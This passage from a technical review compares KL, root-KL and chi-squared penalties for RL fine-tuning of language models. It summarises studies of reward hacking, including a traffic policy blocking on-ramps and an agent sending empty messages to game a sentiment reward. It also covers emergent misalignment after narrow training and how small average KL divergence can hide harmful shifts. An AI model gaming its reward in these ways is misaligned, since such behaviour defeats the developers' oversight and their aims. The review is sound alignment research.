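Moving from the common response to the rare one multiplies the KL divergence by about 8 and √χ² by about 38, but d by less than 3. A root-KL penalty therefore penalises the rare response less, relative to the common one, than a KL penalty does. This is the wrong change if the concern is a policy that favours a response the reference model almost never gave. In the heavy-tailed example, √χ² rises from 100 in the top row to 10,000 in the bottom row while the KL divergence falls towards zero. No policy can gain more than the reward's standard deviation times √χ², so a √χ² penalty remains effective under heavy tails as long as the variance is finite.

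*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the chi-squared divergence suits a learned reward. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses, its average error on a new policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Keeping this divergence small therefore limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy changes.

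χPO changes one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, with the KL penalty alone, but only by up to roughly 11 with both penalties.

An example adapted from their paper shows the benefit. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, answers A and B once each in 200 attempts on average, and useless answers otherwise. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe answer, 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The training data happen to include neither A nor B, and the fitted reward model gives B a reward of 1, which is the true reward for A.

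| Policy | Probability of B | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, best β (0.22) | 8% | 0.42 |
| KL plus chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 3% | 0.47 |
| KL plus chi-squared, best β (about 0.07) | 4% | 0.48 |

A policy that always gave the safe answer would earn 0.5. With a root-KL penalty, a policy could earn at most 0.42 here, because that penalty selects from the same exponential tilts as the KL penalty. The chi-squared term allows other policies, including better ones.

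Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a model of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
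| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The large difference between the methods at β = 0.005 is partly due to penalty strength, because the same β gives χPO a heavier penalty and keeps its policy closer to the reference. When each method uses its best setting, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. The experiment does support the claim that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen β or too much training. For a developer who cannot measure the true reward, this could matter more than a slightly better result at the best setting.

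The theory assumes that more data would make the reward model accurate. If raters consistently prefer padded answers, ε measures only how well the model predicts the raters' preferences, and χPO gives no guarantee about what the developers want.

### A root penalty whose strength comes from the proxy

The closest existing relative of a principled root penalty is in *Correlated Proxies*. It does penalise the square root of a divergence at a constant rate, and the quality of the proxy determines that rate, although the divergence is chi-squared. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward there. The objective is

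$$\text{expected proxy reward}-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

If both rewards are rescaled to have standard deviation 1, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has standard deviation √(1 − r²), so moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². Subtracting this maximum from the proxy's improvement gives a lower bound on r times the improvement in the true reward. Any policy that scores above the reference policy on the penalised objective therefore has a higher true reward than the reference policy.

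Like a tail statement, this rule sets the rate from a quantity the developer can interpret. A correlation r of 0.5 gives λ = 0.87σ, 0.8 gives 0.6σ, and 0.95 gives 0.31σ. A developer could estimate r before training by collecting trusted ratings of the reference policy's responses. But r measures the quality of the reward, not how surprising a given amount of drift would be. The rule also avoids the problem of the exchange rate η, since λ is already in units of reward.

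The square root in the penalty again produces extreme solutions. For a reward that marks answers right or wrong, raising the success rate from q to p increases the expected reward by exactly σ√χ², if the correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Since λ is smaller than σ for any positive correlation, the policy that maximises the penalised objective always answers correctly, however weak the correlation. The guarantee still holds because the true reward also rises, though by less when r is small. In other cases the penalty can be too strong. The paper constructs tasks in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy scores above the reference on the penalised objective.

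The experiments covered five tasks in which optimising the proxy without a penalty is disastrous. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy is average speed, and the policy learns to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway can go faster. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs for the best version of each penalty.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Best KL penalty | Best chi-squared penalty |
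|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −1.15 ± 0.05 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −10.68 ± 0.15 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
| RLHF of a language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 ± 0.11 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |

Either penalty prevents the disaster. The chi-squared penalty is ahead in four tasks, but on the language model its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. The KL versions penalise KL without the root, so the comparison changes both the divergence and the root and cannot show whether the root had any effect. The researchers tried coefficients down to a hundredth of σ, or a ten-thousandth for the language model, and chose each one by the true reward it produced. The results therefore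 do not test whether a developer could calculate λ in advance.

They do suggest that training with a root penalty is feasible. The algorithm estimates χ² from samples and divides λ by the square root of the estimate, so the effective coefficient falls as the policy moves away from the reference model, as it would with a root-KL penalty.

### Small changes that add up over many steps

The largest gains in these experiments came from changing what the divergence compares. A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* also compared occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy encounters each situation and takes each action over time. When the penalty compared only actions, KL and chi-squared performed about equally, with KL slightly ahead in three of the five tasks. On the blood glucose task, neither action-based penalty improved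 on the reference policy, while penalties on occupancy measures cut the loss by about a third.

In the glucose task, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but after many steps the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that no increasing function of the average action divergence can guarantee that the true reward improves in every such task. The proof explicitly allows square-root scaling, so it covers a root-KL penalty on actions.

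The two kinds of comparison are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt, because the response is the only thing the policy affects. They can differ when a language model acts as an agent over many turns, because its tools and users respond to what it does. A small shift in each action could lead to situations the reference policy almost never reached, and choosing between KL and its square root would not fix this.

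### Bounds that contain the root of KL

A root-KL penalty also has a justification of its own. The proof by Aouad and colleagues limits how much a policy can raise the gold reward. The same argument applies to the error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. Suppose the error's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation s. Then for every β > 0,

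$$\text{increase in average error}\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

Choosing the β that makes the right-hand side smallest gives s√(2 KL), which is sd. Therefore

$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\text{proxy improvement}-s\,d.$$

This is the root-KL objective with λ = s. If the proxy improves by 1.5 at d = 2 and s is 0.5, the true reward has improved by at least 0.5. The ordinary KL penalty also gives a valid bound, but it is looser except at d = s/β, where the two bounds are equal.

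Robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case within some set of possibilities, leads to the same expression. Among all distributions within a small KL divergence K of a reference, the worst one shifts the average of a quantity by about √(2K) times its standard deviation. PAC-Bayes bounds also contain a root, but the amount of data sets its scale. In a standard version, for losses between 0 and 1 on n independent examples, the true loss exceeds the measured loss by at most

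$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The KL divergence here is between distributions over model parameters. With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 50 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.054. It covers errors due to a limited sample, and it would not reveal that the loss itself measures the wrong thing.

The bound on reward error depends on s, which is hard to find. Suppose one response in 10,000 has an error of 10 and all others have none. The standard deviation of the error is 0.1, but the Gaussian limit on its tails requires s = 2.3. A developer who checked 1,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing no error. Estimates of the correlation r can miss rare errors in the same way. For heavy-tailed errors, no finite s exists.

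The curves that Gao and colleagues measured pose a further problem. Suppose the proxy reward rises in a straight line with slope c as d grows, while the true reward rises, peaks and eventually falls back to where it began. At that point the whole proxy improvement is error, so s must be at least c. But a root-KL penalty with a rate of c or more cancels any proxy gain, so the policy cannot increase its penalised reward by leaving the reference model. A rate large enough to account for the late decline therefore gives up the early gain as well. An ordinary KL penalty can capture most of that gain, but with s this large the KL bound cannot guarantee any improvement either, so the developer has to find β by measuring the true reward at several distances.

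## Measurements of whether small KL means preserved behaviour

An ordinary KL penalty and a root-KL penalty both limit KL divergence, so neither can control a change in behaviour that leaves the divergence small. Researchers have looked in particular at the loss of old skills while a model learns a new task, and at bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects.

### Forgetting and KL divergence on the new task

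Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

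To look for the cause, they built a miniature version that they could train to completion hundreds of times. A small network first learned two tasks: recognising items of clothing, and responding to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). Further training covered only the digits, and any loss of accuracy on clothing counted as forgetting. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per training method, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each of several measures of change:

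| Measure of how far the network moved | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π), opposite to the usual penalty | 96% |
| KL(π‖π0), as in the usual penalty | 93% |
| Total variation, the largest change in any event's probability | 80% |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 34% to 58% |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 52% to 55% |

A single curve in KL(π0‖π) fitted the networks from both training methods. For the language models, such a curve explained 71% of the variation, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

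The correlation could have a hidden common cause, so the researchers also changed the KL divergence deliberately. The digit task accepts many answers as correct, and they could calculate which set of correct answers was closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both tests suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, regardless of the training algorithm.

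The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0‖π), which has the opposite direction to the usual penalty, KL(π‖π0). This makes sense because the usual direction gives little weight to the loss of a common response. However, the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit task, and it has a practical advantage, because KL(π0‖π) is infinite if the new policy never gives some response that the reference policy gave, even if that response was wrong.

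Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning without any penalty converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0), the usual direction of the divergence. If the network can represent every distribution, this policy is the filtered model that Dymetman describes. The result may help explain why developers of reasoning models could drop the penalty without obvious damage to other skills.

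These results don't favour KL divergence over its square root, d, because both rank the models in the same order. The low figures for weights are evidence against an update-scale prior, which controls the size of the weight changes. One of the three weight measures used the Fisher information to give influential weights more importance, much as one would when calibrating such a prior, and it still explained only 58%. However, the Fisher approximation is accurate only for small changes, and some of these may have been large.

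Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why KL divergence on a new task should disturb old skills. They don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models, but they repeated the supervised chemistry experiments with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off at each size.

### Replications and challenges

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Their tests of forgetting included two safety data sets, because fine-tuning often erodes safety training.

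Training on the model's own current responses contributed more to the difference than the KL penalty did. Reducing the penalty's weight β from 0.05 to zero left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new responses from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

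They illustrate the mechanism with an ideal policy that has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the policy in training can have only one peak, reinforcement learning loses more of the old knowledge than supervised fine-tuning (0.70 against 0.64, measured by overlap with the old peak). If it can have two peaks, supervised fine-tuning loses 0.12 and reinforcement learning loses almost nothing, because it can move one peak without changing the other.

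A KL penalty gave inconsistent results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), which taught models new facts by supervised fine-tuning on invented news articles or biomedical documents. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, four of the results show how much the effect varied:

| Model and training text | Skill tested | Before | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with KL penalty |
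|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, news | Mathematics | 37.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | Mathematics | 49.9 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | Following instructions | 85.3 | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | Following instructions | 85.3 | 85.3 | 80.7 |

In the first row the penalty nearly eliminated the forgetting, but the model's score on the news itself fell from 44.6 to 37.4. In the last two rows the penalised model did worse than the unpenalised one. All the runs for a given model and data set used the same learning rate, so better tuning might have improved the penalised models' results.

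Mathematics, programming and instruction-following declined most in these experiments, and the models had largely acquired these skills after pretraining. For example, Llama's original fine-tuning raised its instruction-following score from 15.6 to 85.3. Developers also do most safety training after pretraining, so its effects may be similarly fragile.

One reason for the mixed results may be that the penalty applies only to prompts from the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that such a penalty can prevent forgetting only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones. It gives a bound based on prompts from the old task instead. If rewards range over an interval of length B, responses have H tokens, and the average KL divergence per token on the old task is k, then

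$$\text{change in average reward on the old task}\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,k}.$$

Since Hk is the KL divergence of the whole response, the right-hand side is Bd/2, the same guarantee that d gives for the probability of an event. This guarantee weakens quickly. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 nats per token, the average reward could change by up to 0.71. A developer also needs the old prompts to calculate the bound, and nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do. The result by Shenfeld and colleagues was attractive because it seemed to make such a list unnecessary. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that result in its theory of forgetting, so the theory does not test it.

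### What an average KL divergence can hide

Reinforcement learning can change how well a model performs by changing very few of its tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using each model's next-token probabilities at every position in responses to problems from a mathematics competition. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions with DAPO, a training method that uses no KL penalty, and at over 98% with the more restrictive SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed them at many more positions.

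They measured change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Their percentages therefore measure how many positions changed, but not how the total KL divergence was distributed across positions.

The few changed tokens accounted for most of the improvement. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens as the original model wrote a response gradually raised accuracy towards the trained model's level. Accuracy fell back to the original model's level when a similarly small number of its tokens were inserted into the trained model's responses. Changes were largest on average near the beginning of a response, where the model chooses an approach. DAPO also reversed some of the original model's high-confidence choices.

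An average hides this kind of change. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 2 nats, or 0.002 per token. Every token might have changed slightly, as when a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, or 999 tokens might be unchanged while the probability of one rises from 10% to 95%. The second change matters far more if that token begins a dangerous answer instead of a refusal, but d is 2 in both cases, so each penalty is the same for both changes.

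Averaging over prompts has the same effect. Suppose a model's rate of complying with a certain kind of harmful request rises from 1% to 99%. The KL divergence on those requests is 4.5 nats. If they make up one prompt in 1,000, they add only 0.0045 nats to the average, which corresponds to d = 0.095. Shifting a 50–50 choice to about 55–45 on every prompt would give the same average.

### Penalties against emergent misalignment

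Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training. In the original example, a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws went on to suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and calculated the penalty on the same harmful training data. GPT-4o-mini then judged the percentage of misaligned responses, both to general questions and within the subject of the training:

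| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut general misalignment by 90% to 92% and misalignment within the subject by 31% to 62%, so it did more than slow all learning equally, although each figure comes from a single run. It also reduced misbehaviour on questions the penalty never covered, which supports the idea that KL divergence on the training prompts can be informative about behaviour on other prompts.

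The researchers got slightly better results by mixing 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. They chose examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did. General misalignment fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model learned the original training data as well as before.

The protection from a KL penalty may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that misbehaviour spreads again after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misbehaviour is the easier solution because it is more stable than misbehaviour confined to one subject and needs a smaller change in the weights. One possible reason is that a model giving bad advice only on medical questions must decide whether each question is medical, and any doubt makes it less likely to give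 the training answers.

A prior that treats a small weight change as simple would favour the broadly harmful solution if that solution needs a smaller update than the narrow one, as in the experiments by Feng and colleagues where regularisation strengthened a hidden preference. A penalty on the policy's outputs at least measures behaviour directly, provided it covers the right prompts.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice while applying a KL penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Of the seven approaches they compared, this penalty and a version of DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the medical task and behaving well elsewhere. Adding the same examples to the training data instead slightly increased general misbehaviour. The KL penalty penalises the model for changing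 its whole distribution of responses to those prompts, whereas ordinary training only rewards it for reproducing particular answers, which it can do by memorising them.

The choice of prompts still mattered a great deal. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right, and it became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. To stop this on problems about greatest common divisors, they needed protective examples on the same topic. Examples about capital cities, for instance, did not help. The results varied widely across six training runs, but they suggest that a penalty on unrelated prompts may protect very little.

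### The cost to harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also measured whether the penalty interferes with harmless learning. They invented an algebra task in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings, so that a model has to give answers it would previously have considered wrong. They compared it with ordinary algebra, reading questions in Faroese, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which they used reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

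| Task | Before | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual symbols | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Algebra, swapped symbols (three levels) | 0 to 1 | 30 to 38 | 0 to 1 |
| Faroese reading questions | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

The penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols but slightly improved its Faroese. Learning a rare language apparently conflicts less with the model's existing behaviour than reversing the meaning of a plus sign does.

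The complete failure is surprising for such a small coefficient. Suppose the loss is −ln π(y) for the correct token y, plus 0.1 times the KL divergence at that token, and the reference policy gives y a probability of one in a million. The policy that minimises this loss gives y a probability of about 69%. So the failure probably also depended on how the code scaled the two terms, or on stopping training too early. Until someone repeats the experiment with several coefficients, the failure is only weak evidence that a KL penalty must prevent this kind of learning.

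### When the reference model only imitates a trusted person

All these experiments assume that the reference model behaves well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question this assumption for reference models that learn by imitating people. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If an agent behaves exactly like the imitator, the KL divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the KL divergence from the agent to the person is infinite. A small KL divergence to the imitator therefore does not guarantee a small one to the person.

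Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computable account of how people behave and gives each one a prior weight that halves with each extra bit in the length of its program. The argument has these steps:

1. Take any account that predicts people well. Modify it so that it makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
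2. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, Δ is small.
3. No past data can count against the modified account, because both accounts have made identical predictions so far. The imitator must therefore give it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues the reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

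If Δ is 20 bits, the total KL divergence is at most about 14 nats. More training data hardly helps, because the bound changes only as simple unprecedented events run out, which happens extremely slowly. This matters if policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues think they often would be for a very capable agent with an imperfect reward.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral served as both the reference policy and a simulated student. A trained agent played the teacher, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to send empty messages, which led the student to reply with empty messages too. Each empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The agent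 used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself gave further empty messages a high probability.

A KL budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the reference model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The original model beat the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, and the 20-nat agent in 89%. When the researchers lengthened the episodes without raising the budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or increased, although the KL divergence per token fell. They therefore recommend that developers track the total KL divergence.

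They had first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient, but could not find a good value. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The budget avoided this problem. A root-KL penalty would probably have made it worse, because it tends to select either no movement or a great deal.

The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The silent teacher was annoying rather than dangerous, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run. Many reference policies have also been through instruction and safety training, so they are no longer pure imitators. Still, any such model gives some probability to nearly every token sequence, and training can find the ones with high reward.

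### Does KL restrain plans or only wording?

One opinion in online discussions of reinforcement learning is that a KL penalty mostly keeps a model's sentences natural and does little to restrain its plans. A model might write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to a reward exploit. The evidence on sparse token changes makes this plausible, because a few tokens can determine the approach that the rest follow.

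The KL divergence of a whole response, though, limits changes to plans as well as wording. If the reference policy carries out some plan once in a billion responses, a policy within 1 nat of it can do so at most about 6% of the time, however it words the plan. This limit weakens as the divergence grows, and at 21 nats a policy could carry out the plan every time. So the opinion seems right only for loose penalties, at least on prompts where developers measure the divergence.

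In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter suggested comparing policies at several scales, such as individual tokens and high-level summaries of the conversation. A long series of empty replies might look much stranger in a summary than token by token. Nobody in the discussion had tested the suggestion.

Another commenter objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. One reply was that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. Someone disagreed because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even when they would never have thought of the steps. A tight limit on KL divergence would exclude some of those steps along with the dangerous ones.

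### Which failures a different penalty shape could address

The square root might help with the swapped algebra symbols. The reference policy produces the swapped token once in a million attempts. If the root-KL penalty is scaled to equal the ordinary one at d = 2, the penalty for making that token certain is 1.38 under ordinary KL and 0.53 under root-KL. A model could learn a large, legitimate change more easily, but the penalty for an equally large harmful change would fall by the same amount.

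Applying the square root to each prompt separately weakens the penalty on harmful changes to a few prompts, relative to slight shifts on every prompt. In the example where one prompt in 1,000 changes from 1% to 99% compliance, the average distance is 0.003, against 0.095 for the slight shift on every prompt. The penalty on the dangerous change is about 30 times smaller, although the average KL divergence is the same. Squaring each prompt's KL divergence would instead make the penalty on the dangerous change 1,000 times larger than the penalty on the slight shift. A developer worried about rare but serious changes should probably use a penalty that gets steeper as a prompt's KL divergence grows, or limit the KL divergence on the worst prompt.

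Preventing the loss of old behaviour requires a different direction of KL divergence or different prompts. A developer could sample the reference policy's responses to trusted prompts and penalise KL(π0‖π), which grows quickly when the new policy stops giving those responses. If the prompts cover only mathematics, nothing computed from the responses can show what the model now says about medicine. KL divergence also depends only on probabilities, so it penalises a change in the probability of a dangerous token no more than the same change for a harmless one. Preventing the dangerous change requires testing the behaviour directly or using a distance that gives more weight to harmful outcomes.

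The exploit that Cohen and colleagues describe would be penalised relatively less under a root-KL penalty. With the two priors that give d > 2 a probability of 1%, the KL penalty for a change of 14 nats is 23 and the root-KL penalty is 12. A limit on total variation distance can be even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that it lets an agent increase the probability of reward-maximising actions even if the reference policy never takes them.

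They propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible account of the trusted person gives it. If three accounts put an action at 30%, 20% and zero, the reference gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference for a language model, and an agent that asks for help too often would be of little use. But if the reference gave a dangerous action zero probability, both the KL penalty and the root-KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that took it.
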